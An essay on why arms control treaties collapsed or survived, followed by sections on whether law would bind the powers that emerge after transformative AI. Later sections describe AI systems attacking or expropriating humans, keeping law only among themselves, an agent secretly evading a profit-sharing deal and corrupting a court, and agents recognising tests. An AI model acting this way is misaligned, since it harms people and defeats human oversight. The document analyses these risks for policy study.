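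The Open Skies Treaty, in force from 2002, let more than thirty countries fly unarmed planes over each other's territory to photograph military sites, but it did not limit weapons. The United States left in November 2020, saying Russia had restricted flights over Kaliningrad and near the Georgian border. Russia left a year later. The United States gave up little by leaving, because its satellites could already photograph almost everything the planes could. Several of its European allies had no such satellites and had asked it to stay.

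### The landmine ban

The mine ban treaty of 1997 forbids members to use, make or keep anti-personnel mines. It has more than 160 members, but Russia, China and the United States never joined. In 2025, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice to leave. The exits took effect between 27 December 2025 and 20 February 2026.

All five governments said they were leaving the treaty because Russia had become more dangerous since it invaded Ukraine. There is little reason to doubt this, since all five border Russia or its ally Belarus, Russia has laid mines across much of eastern Ukraine, and the Finnish parliament voted to leave by 157 to 18. But Norway also borders Russia and stayed in, so the danger alone does not explain the withdrawals.

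If a country is at war when its six months' notice of withdrawal runs out, it remains bound by the treaty until the fighting stops. A ban on a weapon is of little use if members can drop it when they want to use the weapon, but this rule also gave countries that expected a war a reason to leave early. Ukraine, which was already at war and could not leave, announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, although the text does not allow suspension.

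### New START

New START was the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. It took effect on 5 February 2011 for ten years, with one possible extension of five. Each country could deploy up to 1,550 warheads on up to 700 missiles and bombers, and could have up to 800 launchers and bombers in total, including those not in use. Each could carry out up to 18 inspections a year.

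The treaty nearly lapsed in 2021, as the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* recounts. Donald Trump's first administration had offered a short extension if Russia accepted new verification and a freeze on warheads, but Russia refused. Two weeks after taking office, Joe Biden agreed to a full five-year extension. According to *Future of Arms Control In Its Past*, from the think tank CSBA, some experts had wanted a shorter extension that depended on talks about weapons outside the treaty.

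Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023, a year after the invasion of Ukraine, Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty. He said Russia would return only if the United States stopped supporting Ukraine, and that future talks would have to cover British and French weapons. Russia stopped sending data about its forces. A senior diplomat said this included notices of missile tests (Isachenkov, 2023, *Russia stops sharing missile test info with US, opens drills*), but the government soon clarified that it would still announce ballistic missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. The United States then withheld its own data.

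Russia also promised to keep to the treaty's limits, and it apparently did so, with at most a small lapse, for three years after it stopped exchanging information. The US State Department found no large-scale activity above the limits. It judged that Russia was probably close to the warhead limit for much of 2024 and might have exceeded it slightly for part of the year.

On 22 September 2025, Putin offered to keep New START's main limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. The offer included no verification. Trump told a reporter it sounded like a good idea, but his government never formally replied, according to *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026). In the last days before the deadline, negotiators in Abu Dhabi reportedly discussed an informal six-month arrangement. The treaty lapsed on 5 February 2026 without any such arrangement,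 and Trump said he wanted a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty".

### The American case against a treaty with Russia alone

The day after the lapse, Thomas DiNanno, the American official in charge of arms control, objected mainly that the old treaty did not cover Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons, of which Russia has many more than the United States, and did not cover China. The Pentagon projects that China will have 1,000 warheads by the end of the decade (Ozimek, 2026, *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*).

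A rough calculation shows why China's growing nuclear arsenal bothers American planners. When New START was signed, outside experts thought China had about 240 warheads, so the American limit of 1,550 equalled 87 percent of Russia's limit and China's stockpile combined. If China has 1,000 warheads, the same limit equals only 61 percent. The comparison slightly exaggerates the change because the Chinese figures include warheads in storage.

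Whether that matters depends on what the weapons are for. A country that only wants to be able to retaliate does not have to match its rivals' total, as long as enough of its weapons would survive an attack. The Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What’s Next?* (2026) argues on these grounds that the existing American force is more than sufficient. But if the United States wants to destroy enemy missiles before they launch, every new Chinese missile is another target. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026) reports that a Pentagon review would put less emphasis on this task and more on limited nuclear war with smaller weapons. The reduced emphasis on destroying missiles before launch would weaken the case for a larger long-range force.

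China has refused to join talks, saying that its arsenal is far smaller and that Russia and the United States should cut theirs first. Trump said in January 2026 that he would make a deal with Russia without China. China alone therefore seems unlikely to explain why his government didn't accept a one-year freeze, which would have had few drawbacks and could have ended if China's forces grew faster than expected.

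An outside challenger can also lead rivals to cooperate. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that the superpowers used arms control during the Cold War partly to contain challenges to their joint dominance. The non-proliferation treaty is an example. Containing a challenger this way is easier while it is weak, and China is now too strong for the United States and Russia to contain by agreement.

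### After the treaty lapsed

Russia's foreign minister told parliament in February 2026 that Russia would keep to New START's limits as long as the United States did. In July a Russian ambassador blamed the treaty's lapse on American readiness to use its "breakaway nuclear capability", presumably the warheads it keeps in reserve (Sputnik, Russian state media, *New START Treaty Not Extended*, 2026). Six months after the lapse, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that the American government was refusing talks under current conditions (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026). A month later he repeated that they would have to take account of the British and French arsenals, according to VietNamNet's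 *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*. The same article reports that France plans to enlarge its arsenal and stop publishing its size.

Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. They declared that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but they announced no arms control negotiations and no timetable, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin acknowledged afterwards that nobody would have to comply with the declaration.

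As far as outsiders can tell, neither country has begun a large build-up. In August, according to the Arms Control Association, hawks in Congress were still demanding a bigger long-range American force. Both countries could expand their forces quickly, though. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States could put several hundred stored weapons on its bombers within days or weeks, and realistically add 400 to 500 warheads to its submarines over many months. Russia could add about 400 warheads to its land-based missiles and 200 to 300 to its submarines. If both loaded everything they could, each arsenal might nearly double, although the Federation considers this highly unlikely.

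### Weighing the four explanations

The table gives a rough judgement of how much each explanation contributed to each collapse. Others could reasonably disagree with several of the entries.

| Treaty | Balance between members | Rising outsider | New technology | Cheating or domestic politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval treaties | Some: Japan wanted equality, though it was much poorer | Little | Some: aircraft and longer-range ships | Much: hardliners won control of Japan's navy |
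| ABM | Much: Russia had become far weaker | Some: North Korea and Iran | Some: better interceptors | Some: many Republicans had long opposed the treaty |
| INF | Little | Much: China | Little | Much: Russia's missile |
| CFE | Much: one bloc dissolved and the other grew | Little | Little | Some: Russian troops in Georgia and Moldova |
| Open Skies | Little | Little | Some: satellites | Much: Russian flight restrictions and Trump's dislike of the treaty |
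| Landmine ban | Little | Much: Russia, which never joined | Little | Little |
| New START | Little: the two arsenals stayed about equal | Much: China | Some: new Russian weapons and American missile defence | Much: the war in Ukraine, and Trump's wish for a new deal |

The ABM and CFE treaties fit the theory that a deal fails when strength shifts between its members. The United States had gained strength and left the ABM Treaty because it no longer needed the deal, while Russia had lost strength and left the CFE Treaty because the terms no longer protected it. But in three of the seven cases, the dangerous change happened outside the treaty. A model with only two parties leaves out such changes, and a treaty that adjusted its limits only to its members' strength would not respond to them.

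Cheating seems to end a treaty mainly when the other side already has doubts about the treaty. In 1983 American satellites found the Soviet Union building a large radar in Siberia that violated the ABM Treaty. The United States complained for years but stayed in, and in 1989 the Soviet government admitted the violation and agreed to tear the radar down. Russia's later violation of the INF Treaty with a banned cruise missile was arguably no more serious, but the United States had begun to want such missiles itself, and it withdrew in 2019.

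The ABM, INF and CFE treaties all survived the collapse of the Soviet Union. Russia took the Soviet Union's place in the first two, and the CFE members divided the Soviet limits among the successor states. The ABM Treaty lasted another ten years and the INF Treaty almost twenty-eight. The treaties failed as the distribution of power changed.

The law did little to stop countries from leaving these treaties. Japan, the United States and the five countries that left the mine ban gave the required notice, and New START expired. The notice periods did at least give the other members time to prepare.

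### The treaties that have lasted

Several arms control treaties are more than fifty years old and still in force. Members have seriously violated three of the five treaties below.

| Treaty | What it bans | Main violations or threats |
|---|---|---|
| Antarctic Treaty (1959) | Military bases, weapons tests and nuclear explosions in Antarctica | No serious military violation |
| Outer Space Treaty (1967) | Nuclear and other mass-destruction weapons in orbit | The United States said in 2024 that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon for use against satellites |
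| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Nuclear weapons for all members except the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China | Secret weapons work in Iraq, Libya and North Korea, which announced its exit in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006 |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Developing, making or keeping biological weapons | A huge secret Soviet programme |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Making, keeping or using chemical weapons | Syrian attacks on civilians, and Russian use of nerve agents against opponents |

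The Soviet biological weapons programme was probably the worst violation of any arms control treaty. The Soviet government signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then expanded the programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and officials blamed bad meat. Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth in 1992. The convention stayed in force throughout but did not restrain one of its most powerful members, partly because it had no inspectors and vaccine laboratories look much like weapons laboratories.

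The chemical weapons ban has done better. Inspectors watched members destroy more than 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons, and the United States destroyed the last of these in 2023. Members can demand a surprise inspection of any site in another member's territory, but no government used this power in the convention's first 25 years. One reason may be that a government that demands an inspection risks facing one in return.

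The Non-Proliferation Treaty has about 190 members. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers within about a decade, but there are nine today, and three of those never joined the treaty. Some of the credit belongs to the difficulty of building a bomb and to alliances, since Germany and Japan had American protection. The treaty has also run into Coe and Vaynman's problem, that inspections can reveal information useful to an attacker. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites that international inspectors had visited. Iranian officials accused the inspectors' agency of helping to prepare the way for the attacks, and Iran's parliament voted to suspend cooperation with it. Whether or not the accusation was fair, other governments now have more reason to worry about what inspectors learn.

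These treaties differ in how much inspection they allow, so inspection does not explain why they lasted. Members with full rights may inspect any base in Antarctica at any time, which is safe because there are hardly any military secrets there. The biological weapons ban allows no routine inspections.

Most of the surviving treaties require the strongest members to give up little that they badly want. Missiles on the ground or in submarines are usually more useful than the orbiting nuclear weapons that the Outer Space Treaty bans. Chemical and biological weapons are hard to aim, and a country with nuclear weapons has less need of them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets its five most heavily armed members keep their nuclear weapons and bars almost every other country from acquiring them. Antarctica has never been worth a war, and the Antarctic Treaty let members put their territorial claims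 on hold instead of giving them up. Britain and Argentina fought over the Falkland Islands in 1982, but both stayed in the treaty and kept the war out of Antarctica.

The surviving treaties also set no ratio between rivals. Japan's 60 percent limit and the equal limits for two European blocs reflected the balance of power at signing, and each later became a grievance. A complete ban needs no adjustment when power shifts, but the INF and landmine treaties were complete bans too, and both lost members that faced a rival outside the treaty. Nearly every great power belongs to the older bans. China joined all five between 1983 and 1997, before it was strong enough to make others doubt that the treaties were worth keeping.

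Governments may therefore keep these treaties mainly because they don't want the weapons. The Soviet biological programme and Syria's use of gas suggest that a government that wants such weapons will often cheat while remaining a member. Still, the bans do more than reflect governments' existing preferences. South Africa dismantled six nuclear bombs and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, and the United States and Russia spent billions of dollars destroying chemical weapons.

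### When limits outlive the treaty

Governments sometimes keep observing a treaty's limits after it lapses. The 1972 agreement that froze American and Soviet missile numbers expired in 1977, but both governments continued to observe it. Its successor, SALT II, never took effect because the US Senate dropped it after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. Both sides still mostly kept to its limits until 1986, when Ronald Reagan exceeded them. No ratified treaty capped long-range nuclear weapons between 1977 and 1994, although the Federation of American Scientists calls 2026 the first time since 1972 without a treaty cap on them.

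Other limits have lasted for less principled reasons. The ABM Treaty allowed the United States 100 interceptors at one site. Twenty years after leaving the treaty, the country had deployed only 44 long-range interceptors, because they were expensive and unreliable. Most European armies fell far below their CFE limits as governments cut defence budgets. Russia said after 2019 that it would not be the first to deploy missiles that the INF Treaty had banned, but it fired a new intermediate-range missile at Ukraine in November 2024 and dropped the promise the following August. After Japan left the naval treaties, Britain, France and the United States kept the 35,000-ton limit on battleships for about two years, until they suspected, correctly, that Japan was exceeding it. Japan's *Yamato*, begun in 1937, was almost twice that size.

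The New START limits may last for a while because the United States and Russia planned their new missiles and submarines around them, and a faster build-up would compete for money and workers with programmes that are already late. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* notes that the two countries also still use measures agreed during the Cold War to reduce the risk of accidental war. It suggests that China might accept a voluntary three-way limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers, since it is unlikely to exceed that number anyway.

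States accept an informal limit more readily than a treaty because they can abandon it more easily, but it brings no inspections or exchange of data. Satellites can count silos, submarines and bombers, but they cannot reliably count the warheads inside a missile. If one side secretly added a few hundred warheads, the other might take months to notice. It might also wrongly suspect an increase and add warheads of its own in response.

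## Arguments about who would be bound after transformative AI

The arms control treaties that lasted mostly required little of their strongest members. Whether a law or treaty written before transformative AI lasts may also depend on how much it requires of the strongest party, which nobody can yet identify. That party could be an existing government, one state far ahead of all the others, a company or faction that has seized control, or AI systems themselves. Each has a rough historical counterpart that is misleading in some way.

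### Governments that need fewer people

Existing governments might survive the transition with their present constitutions, but much richer and better armed. Something similar happened during industrialisation. In the nineteenth century the British state gained railways, telegraphs and modern weapons, while Parliament and the courts kept working and the vote spread. Optimists add that the American government, under a constitution written in 1787, still taxes and regulates companies far larger than any that existed then.

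Industrial governments came to depend on more of their people, including factory workers, taxpayers, clerks and conscripts, who could all withhold their help. Britain gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 and most women over 30 in 1918, near the end of a war it could not have fought without them. If machines did most of the work and the fighting, a government would lose much less by ignoring its citizens.

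Oil states are a partial test, because a government that lives on oil revenue depends less on taxpayers. Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969 and still is one, while several oil states with weaker institutions have stayed autocratic. Good institutions can apparently survive when a government stops depending on its citizens in one way. But Norway still needed its citizens as workers, soldiers and police.

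Losing human soldiers and officials would probably matter more than losing taxpayers. In Dragu and Polborn's theory, a legal limit can hold even against a ruler who doesn't care about it, because officials may refuse an illegal order. In August 1991 officers of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within three days. Two years later the army shelled the same building on Boris Yeltsin's orders. Soldiers and officials don't always refuse, but so far no ruler has been able to count on their obedience.

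Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), an essay by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that AI could rule out successful rebellion. Past rebellions succeeded because soldiers or officials joined or tolerated them, or because the rebels could beat an army that stayed loyal. A regime that replaced its human supporters with loyal AI systems would no longer have soldiers or officials who might join or tolerate a rebellion, and a large enough advantage in force would prevent rebels from defeating its army.

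The essay also considers the cost of having an AI watch every person all the time. In 2022, renting computing power roughly equal to a human brain cost about $10 an hour, or about $88,000 a year, which was more than the average American produced. But the price of computing has historically fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. After one more such decade, a full-time watcher would cost between about $300 and $15,000 a year.

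Automating the army would also end military coups, and successful coups did more damage to constitutional compliance than any other crisis in the data. The effect on the law therefore depends on whether the machines obey illegal orders. They would restrain a president more reliably than officials ever did if they refused such orders, but if they obey whoever holds the access codes, one person could do what used to require thousands of willing accomplices.

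### One state far ahead of the rest

A state has a decisive strategic advantage if it could overpower all the others whenever it chose. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), William MacAskill expects AI to leave one country or alliance far more powerful than the rest, because AI could speed up its own development and a small lead would then grow.

Suppose two countries follow the same path, six months apart. If each one's capability doubles every year, the leader is always about 1.4 times as capable as the follower. If instead the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable after 12 months, twice as capable after 18 months, and almost five times as capable after 22.5 months. The lead grows this way only if nothing slows the leader down and the follower can't copy its methods.

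The nearest precedent is the United States between 1945 and 1949, when it alone had nuclear weapons. It helped write the United Nations Charter, which restricts the use of force by every member, and did not try to conquer its rivals. But it had only about nine bombs in mid-1946, its soldiers were going home, and it needed allies and foreign bases. It also gave itself a veto in the Security Council, so the Charter did little to constrain it.

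A state with a much larger lead would have fewer of these reasons for restraint. Sanctions work because a country needs what others sell, and a bad reputation hurts a country because it may need partners later. Neither would matter much to a state whose machines could make nearly everything it wanted and defeat any opponent. In the bargaining model used earlier, a dominant state with a 99 percent chance of winning a conflict, and losses from fighting worth 2 percent of what was at stake, would keep only a deal that gave it at least 97 percent.

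Yet 3 percent of an economy a hundred times the size of today's world economy would be three times what the world now produces. A treaty that promised other countries a modest sum might cost the dominant state so little that it had no reason to break it. Forethought's 2023 essay similarly argues that stability in general becomes easier to afford once everyone is very rich. Someone in the dominant state would still have to want to keep the treaty. Voters, judges or officials might, which makes that state's domestic law important to foreigners.

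Foreign competition has also forced governments to change. Japan had largely given up firearms until an American fleet arrived in 1853. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom the same essay cites, argues that Soviet party members lost faith partly because they could see richer and happier societies abroad. A dominant state would have no such rivals, so its laws, good and bad, might last longer.

### A company or a faction in control

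The East India Company is the best-known case of a business that took over a country. The Company defeated the Mughal emperor's army, and in 1765 he granted it the right to collect taxes in Bengal. The Company kept much of the old legal order. It issued coins in an emperor's name until 1835, used Persian in its courts until the late 1830s, and applied a modified Islamic criminal law for as long as it ruled. The old order helped the Company govern but did little to restrain it, and it kept collecting taxes through a famine in 1770 that may have killed millions.

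The British Parliament did restrain the East India Company, first by regulating it from 1773 and then by taking over its territory in 1858, after the Company's Indian soldiers mutinied. An AI company that had overpowered its own government would have no parliament above it, and its soldiers might be machines rather than people who could mutiny.

A faction that seized a government might leave the existing constitution alone at first, as coup leaders often do. Legal forms help reassure the people whose cooperation the faction needs, as the Enabling Act reassured German judges and civil servants. A faction with automated forces would have fewer people to reassure, and so less reason to preserve legal forms, unless its machines had been built to check whether orders were lawful.

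Death has also limited how long a dictator's influence lasts. MacAskill asks what would have happened if Stalin could have trained an AI to imitate him closely, and then filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. But ageing may have shortened dictators' rule less than this suggests. According to Forethought, an analysis by Anders Sandberg found that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer without ageing.

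Companies and governments act through agents, so their promises are worth little if the agents won't carry them out. Suppose two AI companies agree to share their profits so that neither has to race. One of them then instructs an AI agent to maximise the value of the company's shares. The agent could create a second agent that earns money secretly and sends it straight to the shareholders. The money would never appear in the first company's accounts, so the other company could not claim its part. The other company might also worry that the agent would corrupt the court that heard the case.

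The agent in this example does what its owner wants, so making AI loyal does not make it law-abiding. Human employees sometimes report a fraud or refuse to take part, because they have consciences and can go to prison. An AI agent would do so only if its developers had given it some reason to.

### Constitutions and treaties that machines enforce

The same technology could make some laws harder to break than any in history. MacAskill describes, in four steps, how a dominant power could fix a constitution in place:

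- Train an artificial general intelligence to understand the constitution and to have its enforcement as a goal.
- Let that system run the country, or build all police and military machines to obey the constitution and refer disputes to it.
- Store copies in many places, so that no accident or attack destroys them all.
- Start up the original version from time to time, to check whether working versions still have the same goals.

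The last step is included because a system that keeps learning may change its goals. Forethought's 2023 essay suggests putting a decision to several versions and following the majority. If three copies each made a random mistake 1 percent of the time, two or more would be wrong together only 0.03 percent of the time. Voting doesn't help with a mistake that every copy shares, such as a misreading of the constitution from their training. The essay's other suggestions include giving copies the evidence in a different order to see if they still agree. If they don't, a cautious institution could choose a safe option and avoid the subject from then on. It might even forbid philosophical enquiry to stay faithful, which would be a large sacrifice for stability.

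Two countries could enforce a treaty in much the same way. Each would have to verify that all the other's military and police AI was loyal to the treaty, which MacAskill thinks would be possible in principle if researchers learned to read an AI's internal workings. This could solve the commitment problem, because the rising party could hand enforcement to a jointly designed system while the two were still equal, and growing stronger later would not help it escape the treaty. But inspection thorough enough to show what a military AI will do might also show how to defeat it, and Coe and Vaynman found that states refuse this kind of inspection.

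Machine enforcement might also preserve a law's purpose, which written constitutions do badly. MacAskill compares it to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. But even a perfect record of the drafters' minds would not settle questions on which they disagreed. In 1791 Hamilton thought the Constitution allowed Congress to create a national bank and Madison thought it did not, though Madison signed a bill creating a second one in 1816.

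A ruler could start with temporary control and make it permanent in stages. In MacAskill's example, leaders who are secure for 10 years use that time to become secure for 20 more, then for 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". It requires the chance of failure to keep shrinking. If each stage carries a 10 percent risk of failure, only 59 percent of regimes get through five stages, and nearly all eventually fail. If the risk starts at 10 percent and halves at every stage, about 81 percent last indefinitely.

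Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say they are arguing about what is feasible, not what is likely. They also assume that people can solve a fairly simple version of the alignment problem, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. If they are right, whoever wins could make a constitution nearly unbreakable, but that ability gives the winner no reason to choose a constitution that predates its victory. MacAskill thinks the values of the American founders could persist in this way, but only if the United States wins the race and chooses to build them in.

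A permanent law could also be terrible. In March 1861 Congress sent the states an amendment that would have barred any later amendment letting Congress abolish slavery where it existed. Too few states ratified it, and even if enough had, a later government could have ignored it. A machine that enforced the constitution as written would have prevented this. Both Forethought essays accept that locking in bad values would be a disaster, and the earlier one suggests making institutions that can change only in approved ways, such as by democratic vote.

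### If AI systems hold power

AI systems might gain power of their own, and the treaties between the United States and Native American nations are an uncomfortable precedent for what could follow. The government ratified about 370 of them between 1778 and 1871, as it became far stronger than the other signatories. An 1868 treaty guaranteed the Black Hills to the Sioux. Prospectors found gold there in 1874, and Congress took the land three years later. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award of more than $100 million in compensation, but the Sioux have refused the money and still want the land.

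Settlers had a working system of property law throughout but mostly applied it among themselves. The Sioux eventually benefited a little because American judges could be persuaded to take an old treaty seriously. Nobody knows whether such an argument would influence an AI system.

Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), try to give AIs a selfish reason to respect human law. They consider AI systems whose goals conflict with ours, which can plan around what we will do, and which are roughly as capable as people. Under present law such a system is the property of a company that may delete or retrain it at will. The system has reason to strike first, and people who foresee this have reason to shut it down. The article gives these illustrative payoffs:

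| | AIs attack | AIs leave humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AIs 0 |
| Humans leave AIs alone | Humans 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the other side does, each side does better by attacking, so both attack and get 1,000 each, although both could have had 3,000 if neither attacked. Threatening AIs with punishment would not help, because they already expect to be shut down. A contract not to fight would not help either, since there might be no court left to enforce it after a successful attack. AIs would also find it hard to trust a right not to be deleted, because people would have to give something up to honour it and would get little in return.

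Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue, which corporations already have. An AI could then trade a new vaccine for computing time, and a court could enforce the bargain. In their model, each trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades, a party has earned slightly more than the 5,000 it could have got by attacking, so both sides do better by continuing to trade.

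Trade does not remove the danger completely, even in this model. A side that trades while the other attacks still gets nothing, so each will attack if it expects an attack. If the two sides expect only 1,667 trades, each must be 99.9 percent sure the other will trade before it will trade itself. If they expect 3,000, 20 percent is enough. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) likewise describes a game with one peaceful outcome and one violent one. Salib and Goldstein think law can help here too, by giving both sides an obvious arrangement to settle on.

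Their model also leaves out impatience. They say that including it would generally just mean that more trades are needed to make peace worthwhile, but this is true only up to a point. If the two sides trade 100 times a year and value each year's trade 6 percent less than the previous year's, all future trade is worth less than 5,000 trades today. A party that expects to be much stronger soon has a similar reason to stop caring about future trades.

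Improvements in AI pose a harder problem. Salib and Goldstein limit their main argument to AIs that would run a real risk by attacking. Critics point out that an AI could use its property rights to become powerful enough to attack without that risk. Salib and Goldstein reply partly with comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose an AI can do either 100 units of research or 10 units of cleaning in an hour, while a person can do either 1 unit of research or 2 of cleaning. The AI gives up 10 units of research for each unit of cleaning it does, so it gains by trading a person anything less than that to do the cleaning.

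The principle shows that a useful trade exists, but not that the trade is worth more to the AI than taking the land and energy that keep the person alive. Farm horses could still pull things after the tractor arrived, but farmers mostly stopped keeping them. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026), which also favours cooperation, concedes that people could not enforce a cooperative arrangement once AI surpassed them.

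Another argument for bringing AIs under existing law is that if AI outcompetes human workers, our income will depend on shares, property and taxes, which are worth nothing unless the legal system survives. We would start from a strong position, since people own the computers, factories and power stations. AIs would enter the economy gradually, through thousands of ordinary firms, and AIs that leased factories from people would grow faster than those that built their own. Working people already support pensioners they have never met, mostly because paying tax is easier than evading it or emigrating. AIs might support humanity for the same reason, provided the taxes were bearable.

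One weakness of the pensioner comparison is that pensioners vote, and the government that protects them still needs human workers. Groups that lose their economic importance seldom keep their political power for long. European aristocrats, for example, kept many of their titles and some of their land but no longer govern.

Even if AIs want law, they may want it only for each other. *Against Coercion* (2026) expresses the hope that AIs with secure property would keep a social contract with humanity, partly because they needed protection from other AIs. If Anyone Builds It's *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, published online to accompany a book on the dangers of superhuman AI, argues that two AIs could agree to respect each other's property without granting humans any. Robbing humans need not make an AI look untrustworthy to other AIs, just as a farmer who takes eggs from his hens does not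 look like a thief to his neighbours.

AIs might also be able to inspect one another's minds, or jointly build a third AI that both trust. People could not safely join such a deal, because they could not tell an honest design from a fraudulent one. If a single AI came to dominate the rest, it might not need property law. *If Anyone Builds It* compares a world where people own most things and AIs do most of the thinking to a city that legally belongs to mice. The human residents would eventually stop obeying the mice, though nobody can say when.

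This reply is persuasive about AIs that are indifferent to us and far more capable than we are. It is weaker for the period before AIs become that capable, when an AI that broke human law would still risk losing its computers. It also assumes that developers will fail to build AIs that value human law for its own sake.

### How much to discount present laws

People who work on animal welfare have had to quantify this problem. Many food companies have promised to stop buying eggs from caged hens, and charities judge their campaigns partly by how long such promises will matter. One estimate for a Polish campaign put the median at 37 years, and a rough adjustment for transformative AI cut it to nine. Some advisers would count no effects after the transition unless someone can explain why a particular promise would survive it.

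Others object that the future might not be so strange. Ten years after a great change, most of the same people will be alive, with the same tastes and attachment to familiar brands. An automated McDonald's would have no obvious reason to bring back cages. Those who favour the discount answer that companies have treated a 40 percent rise in egg prices as reason enough to drop their cage-free pledges, so they would surely treat a switch to automated management the same way. A more profitable way of farming might also make cages obsolete, and it could be crueller.

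The advisers assume by default that *p*, the chance that the winners comply, is close to zero. That seems sensible for a promise that only public pressure sustains. It is too pessimistic for law in general, since the French Civil Code outlasted a long series of regimes that had no special reason to replace it. But AI could also speed up politics. If half of constitutions normally fail within 19 years, and AI compressed ten years of ordinary political events into one, half would fail in less than two years.

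A law's survival can also do harm. The US Department of Agriculture buys surplus farm products to support prices. If machines carried out such a programme indefinitely, it could keep factory farms running after people had stopped eating meat.

The case for drafting now rests on the idea that early texts set later terms. An early agreement can shape what its signatories do for centuries, but it can also offer nothing to those it leaves out. In June 1494, fifteen months after Columbus returned from his first voyage, Spain and Portugal agreed to divide the newly found lands along a line through the Atlantic, though they had no proper map. Brazilians speak Portuguese today largely because of that line. But the people who already lived in the Americas had no say in the treaty, France and England had not signed it and ignored it, and Portuguese settlers went so far past the line that Spain gave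 it up in 1750.

Private drafts can also matter. In 1862 the Swiss businessman Henry Dunant published a book about wounded soldiers he had seen left on a battlefield, and proposed an international agreement to protect them. Two years later, twelve states signed the first Geneva Convention. Governments that have to deal with AI quickly might also adopt whatever text already exists. AI companies' documents on how their models should behave could have a similar influence, because today's models help produce training data for later ones. But a new training method could just as easily make these documents irrelevant.

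### Which premises history can test

In these arguments, historians can check the claims about people and governments, but not the claims about machines that nobody has built.

| Premise | Can history test it? | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers and officials who refuse orders protect the law | Yes | Coups and crackdowns that failed, compared with those that succeeded |
| Governments that need people less keep fewer promises to them | Partly | Countries before and after they found oil |
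| A party that becomes far stronger breaks its promises to the weak | Yes | Treaties with Native American nations, Hong Kong |
| Early drafts set later terms | Partly | Founding treaties and the constitutions that copied them, including drafts that nobody used |
| Trade with much weaker parties stays more profitable than robbing them | Partly, among people | Colonial trade and conquest |
| AI agents will break the law for their owners | No | Tests on AI agents |
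| Machines can enforce a constitution faithfully for centuries | No | Nowhere yet |
| AIs would keep law among themselves and exclude people | No | Only analogies with animals and conquered peoples |

The claims that can be checked against history give mixed support to the view that law would lapse. People have sometimes saved a constitution by refusing to obey orders, and much stronger parties have often broken their promises to weaker ones. But people within those stronger parties disagreed with one another, so the weak occasionally found an ally in a court or a parliament, whereas an army of identical machines might never disagree.

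Engineers can already test whether an AI agent refuses an unlawful order from its owner. A refusal in a test is weaker evidence than the KGB officers' refusal in 1991, because the agent may recognise the test and its owner can later retrain it to obey.

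## Proposals for agreements meant to survive the transition

Anyone who wants an agreement about the world after transformative AI has to make it early, while nobody knows which country or company will win. Once one has won, it has little reason to promise anything, and the losers have little to offer it. But early drafters also don't know what that world will look like, so they may get the terms badly wrong.

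### Leaving some decisions for later

O'Keefe distinguishes three kinds of ignorance. Under uncertainty, people know the possible outcomes but not which one they will get, as with a coin toss. Under indeterminacy, they don't even know the possible outcomes, as when someone rolls a die without saying how many sides it has. Under unfamiliarity, they know what will happen but have little idea what it will be like, as with a first trip to Uzbekistan.

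Drafters can deal with a coin toss by writing a term for each result, but this doesn't work for the other two. O'Keefe proposes that the parties agree now to be bound by certain later decisions, and to set limits on those decisions. He borrows five tools from existing law.

| Tool | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Option | One party keeps an offer open while the other decides | For $100, a landowner promises to keep an offer to sell at $5,000 open for thirty days |
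| Impossibility doctrines | Courts release a party when an event destroys a basic assumption of the contract | A builder need not finish repairing a grain elevator that has burned down, but a shipper must still deliver if the Suez Canal closes and the voyage grows from 10,000 miles to 13,000 |
| Standard | The parties agree on a general duty and leave the details open | A distributor promises its "best efforts" to keep beer sales high |
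| Renegotiation | A specified event obliges the parties to bargain again | Qatar's 1994 model oil and gas agreement called for new talks if a change in the law hurt the contractor's finances |
| Third-party resolution | An outsider decides what the parties left open | Three neutral experts follow a construction project and rule on disputes as they come up |

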